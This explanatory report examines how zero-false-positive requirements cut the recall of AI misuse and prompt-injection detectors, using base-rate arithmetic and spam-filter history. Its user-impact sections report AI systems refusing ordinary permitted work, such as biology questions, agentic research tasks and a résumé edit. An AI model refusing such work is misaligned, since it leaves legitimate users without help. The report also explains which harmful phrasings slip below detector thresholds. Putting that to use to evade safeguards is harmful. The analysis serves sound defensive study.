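# What zero-false-positive requirements let through in AI misuse detection

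## Misuse detectors, false alarms and the zero-error gate

A misuse detector is software that flags harmful use of an AI system. It may flag a request for help with a weapon or a fraud, a reply that gives such help, or an account with a history of either. Developers run detectors alongside a model because training the model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. Detectors miss some harmful items and flag some harmless ones, which are called false positives or false alarms. To limit false alarms, developers often use a zero-error gate, which means they accept a detector only if it flags nothing in a fixed collection of harmless examples, called the benign reference set. A looser version, more common among AI safeguards, allows the detector to flag a small share of these examples, typically 1% or less.

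Keyword rules can pass a zero-false-positive test and still miss every harmful request they are tested on. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a program that turns the results of simulated attacks on a chatbot into detection rules for the logs that a security team watches. Maiorano ran seven of the first rules on 100 neutral chat prompts, and none fired. The rules aimed at manipulated prompts also failed to fire on any of 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The keywords were stock phrases from jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, whereas the AdvBench requests ask for malware or identity theft in plain prose.

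Maiorano next added terms for the harms themselves to the rules. The new version flagged 31 of the 50 harmful requests, but also 4 of 26 harmless prompts, including a question about the history of computer viruses and a request to explain phishing for staff training. These 26 prompts were a harder test than the first 100 because they included security journalism and security training. Maiorano measured false alarms but did not make them a condition of acceptance. A developer who required zero false alarms would have kept the earlier rules, which found nothing, and rejected the new ones.

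### What a detector takes in and puts out

Detectors come in three main forms. One is the text classifier, a model that scores the text of a request or reply by how likely it is to be harmful. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compares four "text guards" of this kind. They are language models that take only the prompt as input.

An activation probe also returns a score, which it computes from the protected model's activations, the internal numbers that the model produces while processing a request. Karne trained two probes on 3,000 labelled prompts. One uses the activations at the request's last token (a word or piece of a word), and the other learns which tokens to weight across the whole input.

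A written rule is a condition that a person or program sets in advance, usually a pattern of words to look for in a particular field. Agent Threat Rules, an open collection of more than 400 rules for AI agents as of May 2026, gives each rule an identifier, the field to inspect, the pattern, a severity and test cases. Each rule outputs either a match or no match.

*Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) distinguishes soft classifiers, which return a degree of suspicion, from hard classifiers, which return a yes or no. Any soft classifier becomes a hard one once the designer picks a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an item. Most of the argument over false alarms in classifiers and probes is about where to set the threshold.

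The consequences of a flag vary between systems. When a request to Claude Fable 5 is flagged, Anthropic sends it to a less capable model, or pauses the conversation if the user has turned off automatic switching. The security company NeuralTrust describes probes for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that pause a reply partway through while a second check determines whether to block it, and also describes enforcement against the person making the requests. Rules like Maiorano's send an alert to a human analyst.

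AI agents call tools such as email search or a calendar. The detector often screens what these tools return, because an outsider may have planted instructions there (a prompt injection). In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen such detectors in a setting where a flag either drops the tool's output or stops the task and asks a human. In both cases, a false alarm prevents the agent from completing the user's task. One widely used detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password change. At its default threshold, it flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs, which was enough to stop 59.8% of the tasks. A team using it would understandably want a stricter threshold.

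### Counting the errors

Suppose a developer tries a detector on 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful requests at three thresholds. The numbers below are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, passed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 900 | 90% | 10% | 47% |
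| 0.80 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 990 | 60% | 1% | 86% |
| 0.97 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 1,000 | 20% | 0% | 100% |

The four columns of counts show how many cases had each possible outcome: true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives, in that order. Three rates summarise these counts.

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flags. At a threshold of 0.80 it is 60 out of 100. Security papers also call it the detection rate or true-positive rate.
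- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the detector flags, here 10 out of 1,000.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful, here 60 out of 70.

Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful. In live use, that share is far lower than the one in eleven used in this example.

The detector in the bottom row has perfect precision and would pass a zero-error gate, but it misses 80 of the 100 harmful requests. Real detectors can show the same pattern. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detection, reports 99.2% precision and 14.1% recall for a layer of 75 hand-written patterns. A few of that layer's flags were wrong, so its false positives were near zero rather than zero.

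Plotting recall against FPR at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number. Cormack interprets this number as the probability that a random spam message scores higher than a random legitimate one. The example above has 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the harmful request scores higher. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

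A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch nothing at zero false alarms. Suppose it scores 1,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. One harmless request scores highest, followed by all 100 harmful requests and then the other 999 harmless ones. The harmful request has the higher score in 99,900 of the 100,000 harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.999. But any threshold high enough to avoid flagging the top-scoring harmless request also misses every harmful one, so recall at zero false alarms is 0%.

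Measured gaps are less extreme but still large. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that use a model's internal signals to spot jailbreaks. On Meta's Llama-3, a detector called MTK had an AUROC of 0.962, averaged over twelve families of jailbreak. With the threshold set for a 5% FPR on real users' harmless prompts, it flagged 74.2% of the attacks on average. Moving the threshold to a 1% FPR, with the ranking of prompts unchanged, reduced that to 17.4%.

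### The two forms of the gate

For a detector that returns scores, the gate is a way of choosing the threshold:

1. Collect the benign reference set.
2. Run the detector on every example in it and record the scores.
3. Find the highest score.
4. Set the threshold there, so that the detector flags only items that score higher still.

Tehabsim and colleagues write the general rule as a quantile. If C is the benign set, s(x) the score of item x, and α the share of false alarms that the designer will accept, then the threshold is

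τ(α) = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x) for x in C,

and the detector flags x when s(x) > τ(α). Setting α to zero turns the quantile into the maximum, which is the zero-error gate. In practice designers may also just turn the threshold up by hand. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, an evaluation of prompt scanners, recommends a threshold of 0.98 for one of them, a scanner named Vigil, and *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) suggests 0.999 where false positives are critical.

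A written rule has no score to adjust, so the developer applies the gate by choosing which rules to keep. The developer runs each candidate rule over the whole benign set. If a rule matches even one example, the developer either discards it or narrows it and tests it again, regardless of how many harmful items it would have matched. The remaining rules are used together, and an item is flagged if any of them matches.

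Testing a rule on harmless data is sensible in itself. In *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection, Google's Gemini model mistook a harmless program for malware because of one suspicious behaviour. The researchers had Gemini turn that suspicion into a rule and ran the rule on the harmless programs from the first month of their data. It flagged 158 of 7,006 (2.3%), so the behaviour was fairly common in ordinary software. A zero-error gate would reject that rule, but it would also reject a rule that flagged only one program.

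Rule tests in practice differ in how strict they are and in how much harmless data they use. SigmaHQ, which maintains some 3,000 community-written rules for security logs, runs proposed rules against baseline Windows logs in an automated workflow called *goodlog-tests* and keeps a file of known false positives. *RuleForge* (2026) describes a system that generates rules for web attacks and tests them for precision. A rule passes if more than 70% of the internet addresses it matches are labelled malicious. Agent Threat Rules requires only one harmless example in a rule's own tests if the rule is experimental and five if it is stable.

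A rule set can pass such tests and still have almost any recall. In May 2026 Agent Threat Rules recorded 98.0% recall on a collection of jailbreaks found in the wild and 1.3% on AdvBench, the collection on which Maiorano's first rules failed. Adam Lin, the project's maintainer, confirmed in Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* that every rule in those evaluations had passed its own tests. The project's documentation describes the low figure as expected, because the rules target structured attacks on agents and AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests. That is a fair defence of the rules, but a user who expected them to cover both kinds of input could not have learned otherwise from the tests.

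Whether a zero-error detector uses a score threshold or a set of rules, adding benign examples can only reduce what it flags or leave it unchanged. A new benign example raises the threshold if it scores above the current maximum, and it removes any surviving rule that it matches.

### Literal zero and a near-zero budget

Allowing very few false alarms is easily confused with allowing none. Karne set every detector's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, which permits 100 false alarms. A zero-false-alarm requirement would mean setting the threshold so that none of those 100 prompts was flagged, and the one with the most suspicious score would determine where it had to be.

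Published AI safeguards usually have a false-positive budget, a small non-zero rate that the designer accepts, mostly between 0.05% and 1%. A target of exactly zero is better suited to written rules, because a developer can inspect and delete each rule that causes a false alarm. Even with written rules, zero is hard to sustain on a large set of harmless samples. By June 2026, Agent Threat Rules had a strict subset of rules meant for automatic blocking, which still flagged roughly 0.24% of about 65,000 harmless samples, compared with about 9% for all the rules together. According to the project's documentation, the strict subset also catches fewer attacks.

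Neither version of the requirement makes poor detection inevitable. *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026) compared several ways of automatically writing rules to detect network intrusions. Two of them produced no false alarms on harmless traffic from connected devices, but one detected 14.7% of attacks and the other 81.5%. The 81.5% is probably higher than it would be for new attacks, because the method was tested on the same attacks from which it had generated its rules. Still, nobody could have distinguished the two methods by their false-alarm rates, which were both 0.0%.

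Detectors differ just as widely in how many attacks they catch when almost no false alarms are allowed. At a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) on one set of agent tasks in Liu's test, PIGuard flagged 2.1% of the injected tool outputs, and a detector from Horizon-Labs flagged 82.2%. The Horizon-Labs detector had also flagged none of 339 harmless outputs at its default threshold, so a team that required zero false positives on those outputs would have accepted a good detector. General-purpose language models used as safety classifiers fall between these two. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, the model QwQ-32B reached 21.5% recall at a 1% FPR when it reasoned before answering. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that instructing the model to flag only when at least 90% certain raised recall to 40.1%.

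Some developers accept many more false alarms where they think a miss could be catastrophic. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the many false positives as a deliberate trade-off.

### What lies below the line

A low recall figure shows how much misuse a detector misses but not what kind. Under a zero-false-positive gate, a detector that scores items misses the harmful ones that score no higher than the highest-scoring harmless example. A rule-based detector misses the harmful items that match none of the rules that passed the gate, either because every rule that would have matched them also matched something harmless or because nobody wrote a suitable rule.

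The harmful requests that a strict gate lets through are probably not a random sample of all misuse, so the loss of coverage is probably uneven. Maiorano's broadened rules raised false alarms on prompts about viruses and phishing, so the harmful requests that a strict gate could miss there are those that use the same vocabulary as a security trainer or a historian. Karne looked at 344 harmful requests that the protected model refused in one wording and answered in another. At a 1% false-positive budget, the four text guards each let through between 153 and 321 of them in a wording that the model answered.

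## Why rare misuse pushes designers towards zero false alarms

Almost all requests to a public AI system are harmless, so a detector has far more chances to raise a false alarm than a true one. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson illustrates this problem with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because about a hundred healthy people test positive for every sick person who does. Ignoring the rarity of the disease when interpreting the result is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied the point to software that detects network break-ins, and it is also the strongest argument for very low false-alarm rates in AI misuse detection.

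### Precision when misuse is rare

Suppose a share b of all items is harmful, and a detector has recall r and false-positive rate f. Out of N items, bN are harmful and the detector flags rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the true flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

When harmful requests are rare, the harmless share, 1 − b, is almost 1. By Bayes' theorem, false flags then outnumber true ones unless the false-positive rate, f, is below about r × b, where b is the share of requests that are harmful and r is the share of those that the detector catches. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, even a detector that catches every harmful request needs a false-positive rate below about one in 100,000 before most of its flags are right.

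Axelsson's example is a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in about ten records each, or 20 in total. A detector with perfect recall and an FPR of 1 in 100,000 would flag those 20 records and about 10 harmless ones, for a precision of 66%. With a more realistic recall of 70%, it would flag 14 intrusive records and the same 10 harmless ones, for a precision of 58%. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise an attack does. Several detectors in the literature at the time had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. The requirement is extremely strict, but it still allows a small number of false alarms.

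As an illustration, suppose an AI service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and uses a detector with 80% recall. The last column of the table assumes that each reviewer works an eight-hour shift and checks twelve flags an hour, the pace used in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022).

| False-positive rate | False flags a day | True flags a day | Precision | Reviewers needed |
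|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 80 | 0.08% | about 1,040 |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 80 | 1.6% | about 53 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 80 | 44% | about 2 |

Published AI safeguards usually have FPRs between those in the first two rows, where more than 98% of this detector's flags would be wrong. Large services also have far more traffic than in this example. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. If almost all of those were harmless, an FPR of 0.05% would mean about 1.25 million false flags a day, and 0.001% would still mean 25,000.

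Test results can hide the problem, because test sets usually contain far more misuse than live traffic does. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) reports 90% precision for one setting of a guardrail on biological requests, with 60% recall and a false-positive rate of 6.7%. These figures are consistent only if about half the test items were harmful. If one request in 100,000 were harmful, the same guardrail would raise about 11,000 false alarms for every harmful request it caught.

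### Reviewers who stop trusting alarms

Axelsson expected most operators to stop trusting a detector once half its alarms were false. He based this estimate on research into power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

When attackers stole payment card data from the US retailer Target in 2013, a new $1.6 million detection system spotted the malware. A security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) suggest that staff may have doubted the alarm. Target's staff had also switched off the system's ability to delete malicious files automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues think this is common because frequent false alarms make teams unwilling to let a detector act without human approval.

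"99% False Positives" takes its title from an estimate by one lead analyst, who was among 21 people interviewed at seven security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks. Most of the alarms these analysts dismissed were "benign triggers", where a rule matches exactly what its author intended but the activity has a legitimate explanation. One example is a rule that correctly detects outdated versions of Java at companies that have decided to keep using them.

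In a later study, *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts recorded at a supercomputing centre in Illinois between 2018 and 2022. A security team of nine faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack, while 49% were benign triggers and at least 27% came from failed attacks. The network alerts also missed four of the eleven successful attacks that the researchers examined.

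It is less certain whether many false alarms make analysts worse at their work. Alahmadi and colleagues cite an earlier interview study in which practitioners did not see false positives as a significant problem. *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes a platform for testing the question, on which 51 people each judged 50 simulated alerts. Half the alerts were false for one group and 86% for the other, according to Layman and Roden (2023) in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019) concluded from the results and from personal experience that analysts become comfortable with many false alarms, which teach them what normal activity looks like. But *Cry Wolf* notes that often more than 95% of a live detector's alarms are false, and analysts who can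 cope with 86% may not cope when only one alarm in 10,000 is real.

### Users blocked by mistake

Reviewers care about precision because they see only what the detector flags. Users with harmless requests are affected by the false-positive rate (FPR). At an FPR of 1%, someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day can expect a false flag every five days, and at 0.05%, one every 100 days. These averages assume that false flags are spread evenly across users, but in practice they fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse, especially biologists and security engineers.

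In September 2026, Constantinides and Quick (*Asking open models about molecular biology*) asked several models how saponin, a soap-like compound, helps to remove human DNA from clinical samples before sequencing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered, as did four open-weight (freely downloadable) models, two of which Quick graded above Opus 5. Although they tested only one question, the researchers concluded that biologists need a backup model for work that Claude refuses. This also creates a security risk, because the backup is likely to have weaker safeguards. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, even the most cautious open-weight model tested refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology prompts.

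The rate of such refusals varied widely in larger tests. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% across 16 combinations of model and software. Most refusals came from filters that the provider runs around the model. For GPT-5.5, these filters blocked 40% of the tasks, and the model itself refused 4%. Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer who worked on the project, said of using frontier AI in May 2026 that "my daily experience is one of frustration." LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* found that the classifier Llama Guard 4 refused 22 of 40 legitimate tasks. The tasks that classifiers refused most often all named a disease or hazard.

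SecureBio's results are more reassuring. Nearly all of the 52 models it tested answered almost all of 144 harmless prompts, and the lowest score was 75%. The mistakes were mostly on questions close to dangerous topics. The two sets of results probably differ because LatchBio used long research tasks full of words such as "pathogen", while SecureBio used individual questions.

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 shows the problems that false alarms cause when a developer deliberately accepts them. In the launch announcement, Anthropic described the safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal" and reported that more than 95% of sessions never switched to a weaker model. *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026), a press report from the same month, quotes an immunologist's complaint that the word "cancer" alone triggered the biosecurity filter, and mentions a bug report that the model refused to help edit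 a security architect's résumé. False alarms also hindered outside scrutiny. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model.

In August 2026 Anthropic retrained its biology classifier and cut biology-related model switches by about 85% in its tests. Most of the earlier switches had therefore been for requests that the company no longer saw a need to block. By contrast, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new security classifier, introduced in June, that blocks a reported way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging more often than before. A false alarm can also cost the user money. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company charges for biology requests it blocks before the model produces any output, to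 discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

### From very low to zero

These costs justify a very low rate of false alarms, but some security advice goes further. An O'Reilly guide notes that precision is highest when the false-positive rate is zero, and concludes that a system with fully trustworthy alerts "should not generate any false positives". In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) tells designers to leave out any rule with even a remote chance of firing on harmless activity. Axelsson also warns that broadening a pattern to catch more variations of an attack raises the risk of false alarms, so the advice favours narrow patterns. The pressure continues after release, when maintainers add exceptions to silence false alarms. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), those exceptions accumulate.

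The arithmetic does not support going all the way to zero regardless of the cost in recall. Dividing true flags by false flags gives

true flags / false flags = (r / f) × (b / (1 − b))

Changing the threshold doesn't change the base rate b, so it raises precision only if it raises the ratio of recall to FPR. A stricter threshold must therefore cut false alarms by a larger factor than it cuts detections. When the jailbreak detector MTK moved from a 5% to a 1% FPR, it lost most of its detections, but the ratio rose only from 14.8 to 17.4, so each flag was only slightly more likely to be correct.

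With zero false positives, precision is 100% whatever the recall, so it doesn't show how much misuse gets through. Neither does the probability that an unflagged request is harmless, which Axelsson also calculated and found to stay close to 100% whatever the recall. In the example of 10 million requests, 99.999% of unflagged requests would be harmless even if the detector never flagged anything. A designer has to measure recall separately to find out how much misuse a zero-false-positive requirement lets through.

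Suppose the detector in the last row of the table could reach zero false alarms only by lowering its recall from 80% to 5%. It would avoid 100 false flags a day and miss 75 more harmful requests. With 175 fewer flags to check at twelve an hour, reviewers would save about 15 hours of work a day in total. The change would be worthwhile only if a missed harmful request did less damage than about 1.3 false flags. That might be true of mild spam, but it is hard to believe of help with a weapon. Anthropic made the opposite choice for Fable 5, whose classifiers deliberately block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests.

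The base-rate argument applies to a system's final action, not to every component. Axelsson imagined one security officer who had other duties and could respond to only a few alarms, so the alarms that reach the officer must be precise. A detector that sends requests to a second, more careful check can make many more mistakes, as long as the second check removes most of them. How strict the final step must be depends on what it does. A Fable 5 user mistakenly switched to a weaker model gets lower-quality responses in one conversation, while a user mistakenly banned could lose their account. A false-positive limit very close to zero is therefore much easier to defend for bans than for switches.

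How low the FPR must be also depends on the base rate, which designers rarely know. Axelsson called the probabilities in the original example "subjective" and asked for measurements to replace them. A tenfold error in the base rate changes precision about as much as a tenfold change in the FPR. With 80% recall and an FPR of 0.05%, precision is 1.6% if one request in 100,000 is harmful, 14% if it is one in 10,000, and 62% if it is one in 1,000. The definition of harm can make an even larger difference. Of the alerts that Yang and colleagues studied, 0.01% were correct if only successful attacks count, and at least 27% were correct if failed attacks count too.

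AI developers face the same problem of definition with dual-use requests, which can serve either research or an attack. SecureBio's test includes 149 prompts that SecureBio thinks models should refuse for the general public but answer for verified researchers. On that view, whether a flag is a false alarm depends on who sent the request. Anthropic already runs verification programmes that give life scientists less restrictive safeguards and allow security professionals to apply for access. The base rate of harmful requests probably also differs between groups of users. If one request in 1,000 is harmful among accounts with a history of misuse and one in a million among verified scientists, 62% of the flags from the detector with 80% recall and a 0.05% FPR would be correct in the first group and 0.16% in the second.

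## How a zero-error threshold cuts detection, and what spam filters showed

How much misuse a zero-error threshold misses depends on how much the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap and how many harmless examples the developer tests. A simple model shows the size of both effects. Spam filters provide real measurements, because their designers also wanted almost no false alarms and tested the filters on tens of thousands of messages.

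### A worked example

Suppose that the scores of harmless requests follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful requests follow the same curve, moved up to a mean of 2. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. For a threshold t,

FPR = 1 − Φ(t)

recall = 1 − Φ(t − 2)

The AUROC is Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.64 and recall is 64%. At 1%, the threshold is 2.33 and recall is 37%.

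Under a zero-error gate, the threshold is the highest score among the n examples in the benign reference set. The chance that all n score below t is Φ(t)^n. The median highest score is the t at which this chance is one half. For n = 1,000, that means Φ(t) = 0.5^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.9993, so t is about 3.20 and recall is about 12%.

The table shows the same calculation for other sizes of benign set. The last column is for a better detector, with a mean harmful score of 3 and an AUROC of 0.98.

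| How the developer sets the threshold | Threshold | True FPR | Recall, harmful mean 2 | Recall, harmful mean 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% budget | 1.64 | 5% | 64% | 91% |
| 1% budget | 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 75% |
| Highest of 100 harmless scores | 2.46 | 0.7% | 32% | 70% |
| Highest of 1,000 | 3.20 | 0.07% | 12% | 42% |
| Highest of 10,000 | 3.81 | 0.007% | 3.5% | 21% |
| Highest of 1,000,000 | 4.83 | 0.00007% | 0.2% | 3.4% |

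Under a zero-error gate, a larger benign set makes the gate stricter and the detector weaker, because no false alarms are allowed however large the set becomes. A developer who tests the first detector on 10,000 harmless examples instead of 100 ends up with about a ninth of the recall, even though more testing is normally good practice. A 1% false-positive budget avoids this problem. It allows 10 false alarms on 1,000 examples and 100 on 10,000, so the threshold stays near 2.33 and a larger set only makes it more accurate.

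The stricter thresholds make each flag more likely to be correct. Raising the threshold from one that allows 1% false positives to the highest score among 1,000 harmless examples cuts false alarms by a factor of about 14, but the detector then misses about two thirds of the misuse it used to catch.

Real scores may not follow a normal curve. If harmless requests never score above a certain limit and many harmful ones do, recall levels off as the set of harmless requests grows. If a few harmless requests score extremely high, recall falls faster than in the table.

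### How a single example can set the threshold

The highest score in a sample depends on one example, so it varies a lot from sample to sample. Suppose many teams test the first detector in the table, and each sets the threshold to get zero false alarms on its own random sample of 1,000 harmless requests. About a tenth of the teams would get recall above 20%, and another tenth would get recall below 4.5%.

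One outlier among the harmless examples lowers recall more than ordinary sampling variation does. If 99 of 100 harmless examples have ordinary scores and the last scores 4, the zero-error threshold becomes 4 and recall drops from about 32% to about 2%. If a 1% false-positive rate were allowed, the outlier would be the one permitted false alarm, and the threshold would stay at the next-highest score.

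In the extreme case, a harmless example gets the highest score the detector can give, and the detector can meet the zero-false-positive requirement only by flagging nothing. PIGuard, the prompt-injection detector that gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password change, would have this problem if that message were in the benign set.

Labelling mistakes have a similar effect. Suppose the benign set contains k mislabelled harmful requests that are typical of harmful requests in general. The threshold must be at least as high as the highest of their scores. If a new harmful request is ranked with those k requests by score, it is equally likely to take any place, so it has a 1/(k + 1) chance of coming first. Average recall therefore cannot exceed 1/(k + 1), however well the detector separates harmful requests from harmless ones. One mislabelled request limits average recall to 50%,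 and 30 limit it to about 3%.

Thirty mistakes in 1,000 is realistic. In *Learning at Low False Positive Rates*, Yih, Goodman and Hulten estimated that very roughly 3% of the labels Hotmail users gave their own email were wrong. For example, some users had marked phishing messages as good. Other messages had no clearly correct label, because the same newsletter could be spam to one recipient and a subscription to another.

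More careful labelling also leaves errors. *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, by Cormack and Lynam, describes 49,086 messages that one person, "Mr. X", received over eight months. The first labels came from Mr. X's spam filter, with corrections where he had noticed and reported a mistake. Cormack and Lynam then ran several other filters over the mail and rechecked every message on which a filter disagreed with the label. They found 421 spam messages labelled as legitimate, compared with 9,038 messages that really were legitimate. Leaving those 421 labels uncorrected would have made the best filters' measured false-positive rates more than ten times too high.

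The 421 messages were probably not typical spam, because they had already got past one filter and a human reader, so labelling mistakes like these may raise the threshold less than the 1/(k + 1) rule implies. Correcting the labels also takes fairly little work under a zero-error gate, because only the highest-scoring "harmless" examples affect the threshold. A developer can recheck those by hand and work downwards until the labels are right.

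Odd but harmless examples can cause false alarms even when every label is correct. Seewald's *Combining Bayesian and Rule Score Learning* describes an experiment in which the open-source filter SpamAssassin still flagged one legitimate email after training on the whole mailbox. The email had no text and a large Microsoft program attached, and was apparently meant as a joke. Deleting such an example from the benign set restores recall but also hides a false alarm that real users will meet.

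### Which harmful items go first

As the threshold rises, the detector misses harmful requests in order of score, starting with those that look most like harmless ones and ending with the most blatant. In the worked example, half of all harmful requests score below 2, so a threshold of 3.20 misses typical harmful requests and catches only the highest-scoring eighth or so.

Moving the threshold cannot change this order; it only selects a different point on the same ROC curve. To catch more misuse at the same FPR, a developer has to change the scores, for example by giving the detector information that separates the overlapping requests. As the last column of the table shows, when the gap between the means grows from 2 to 3, recall at the typical maximum of 1,000 harmless examples rises from 12% to 42%. The better detector still loses almost all its recall when the benign set reaches a million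 examples.

### Why spam filters had to avoid losing mail

Spam filter designers had good reason to fear false positives. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, judged that for most users, missing a legitimate email was "an order of magnitude worse" than receiving spam. He also noticed that false positives become more dangerous as a filter improves, because users of a good filter stop checking the spam folder and are less likely to find a legitimate message there. A slide from the SpamAssassin project, *Accuracy and False Positives*, also describes false positives as much worse than spam that gets through.

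The harm of losing a legitimate message depends on the message. Cormack's review contrasts an advertisement from a frequent-flyer programme, which hardly anyone would miss, with a message from a spouse to come home right away. Cormack also warns against treating lost mail as a simple percentage, because such losses are rare and have unusual causes. Missed spam usually matters less than lost mail, but missed viruses and phishing messages may be exceptions.

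Graham's filter favoured legitimate mail without requiring zero errors. It counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones to estimate the probability that a message containing that word was spam. For a new message, it combined the 15 probabilities furthest from 50% and flagged the message if the result was above 90%. To reduce false positives, Graham counted every occurrence in legitimate mail twice. The filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and at first had no false positives.

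Graham's filter did not keep its record of zero false positives. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003) reported five in about 7,740 legitimate emails, or 0.06%, excluding a few borderline cases. One of the five was a message from Egypt written in all capitals. Graham had recently made the filter distinguish capitals from lowercase, which improved it overall but made this message look like a fraud. He treated such errors as bugs to fix one by one, and thought the sample was too small for the rate to mean much.

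Graham's filter still caught all but 4 of about 1,750 spam messages in one month, with three false positives. Most messages scored close to 0% or 100%, so the exact threshold hardly mattered. The filter was also trained on one person's mail and used only on that person's mail, which is much easier than filtering the traffic of a public service.

Even so, the spam that got through was the kind we would expect from the worked example. Two of the four missed messages used words common in Graham's legitimate mail. Graham, a programmer, also had trouble filtering advertisements for contract programming, because they were full of the same words as real messages from colleagues.

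Developers of SpamBayes, another open-source filter, held that the only method with a false-positive rate of zero is one that never calls anything spam. If a filter gives a message a 99.95% probability of being spam and its probabilities are accurate, about one such message in 2,000 is legitimate. Human readers make mistakes too. Cormack's review cites a researcher who carefully sorted the same 1,900 messages twice and classified three of them, or 0.16%, differently the second time. In the SpamBayes developers' view, users have to decide what rate of lost mail they can tolerate, which is as much a social judgement as a technical one.

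### Spam missed when filters lose 0.1% of legitimate mail

The largest public comparison from this period used a near-zero limit on false positives. In 2005 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual series of tests for search and filtering software, evaluated 53 spam filters on 318,482 messages. Each filter received one message at a time, in chronological order. It returned a verdict and a score, then received the correct answer before the next message arrived.

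Cormack (2006), in *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, describes a majority opinion that avoiding the loss of legitimate mail matters more than catching spam, "but not at all costs". The organisers did not want to decide how much more it matters, so they reported several measures. One was the share of spam that a filter would miss if its threshold were set to lose 0.1% of legitimate mail. The organisers ignored the filter's own verdicts, found that threshold afterwards, and counted the spam that scored below it. This gives a best case, because a real user has to choose the threshold before the mail arrives.

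The public test collection contained 39,399 legitimate messages, mostly from the energy company Enron, and 52,790 spam messages. A filter that loses 0.1% of the legitimate mail loses about 39 messages. Cormack selected 17 filters as the best from each group, and the table shows six of them.

| Filter | AUROC | Legitimate mail lost, own threshold | Spam missed, own threshold | Spam missed at 0.1% of legitimate mail lost |
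|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jožef Stefan Institute | 0.9998 | 0.23% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| SpamAssassin (Bayesian part only) | 0.9994 | 0.25% | 1.29% | 2.6% |
| SpamBayes | 0.9984 | 0.26% | 4.10% | 6.9% |
| York University | 0.9954 | 0.92% | 1.74% | 34.2% |
| DSPAM | 0.9923 | 1.04% | 0.99% | 88.8% |
| Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | 0.9854 | 0.91% | 9.40% | 34.9% |

At this strict setting, nine of the 17 filters missed less than 8% of the spam, while the other eight missed between 34% and 99.5%. Filters could therefore detect spam well with almost no false positives, but only if they ranked very few legitimate messages above the spam.

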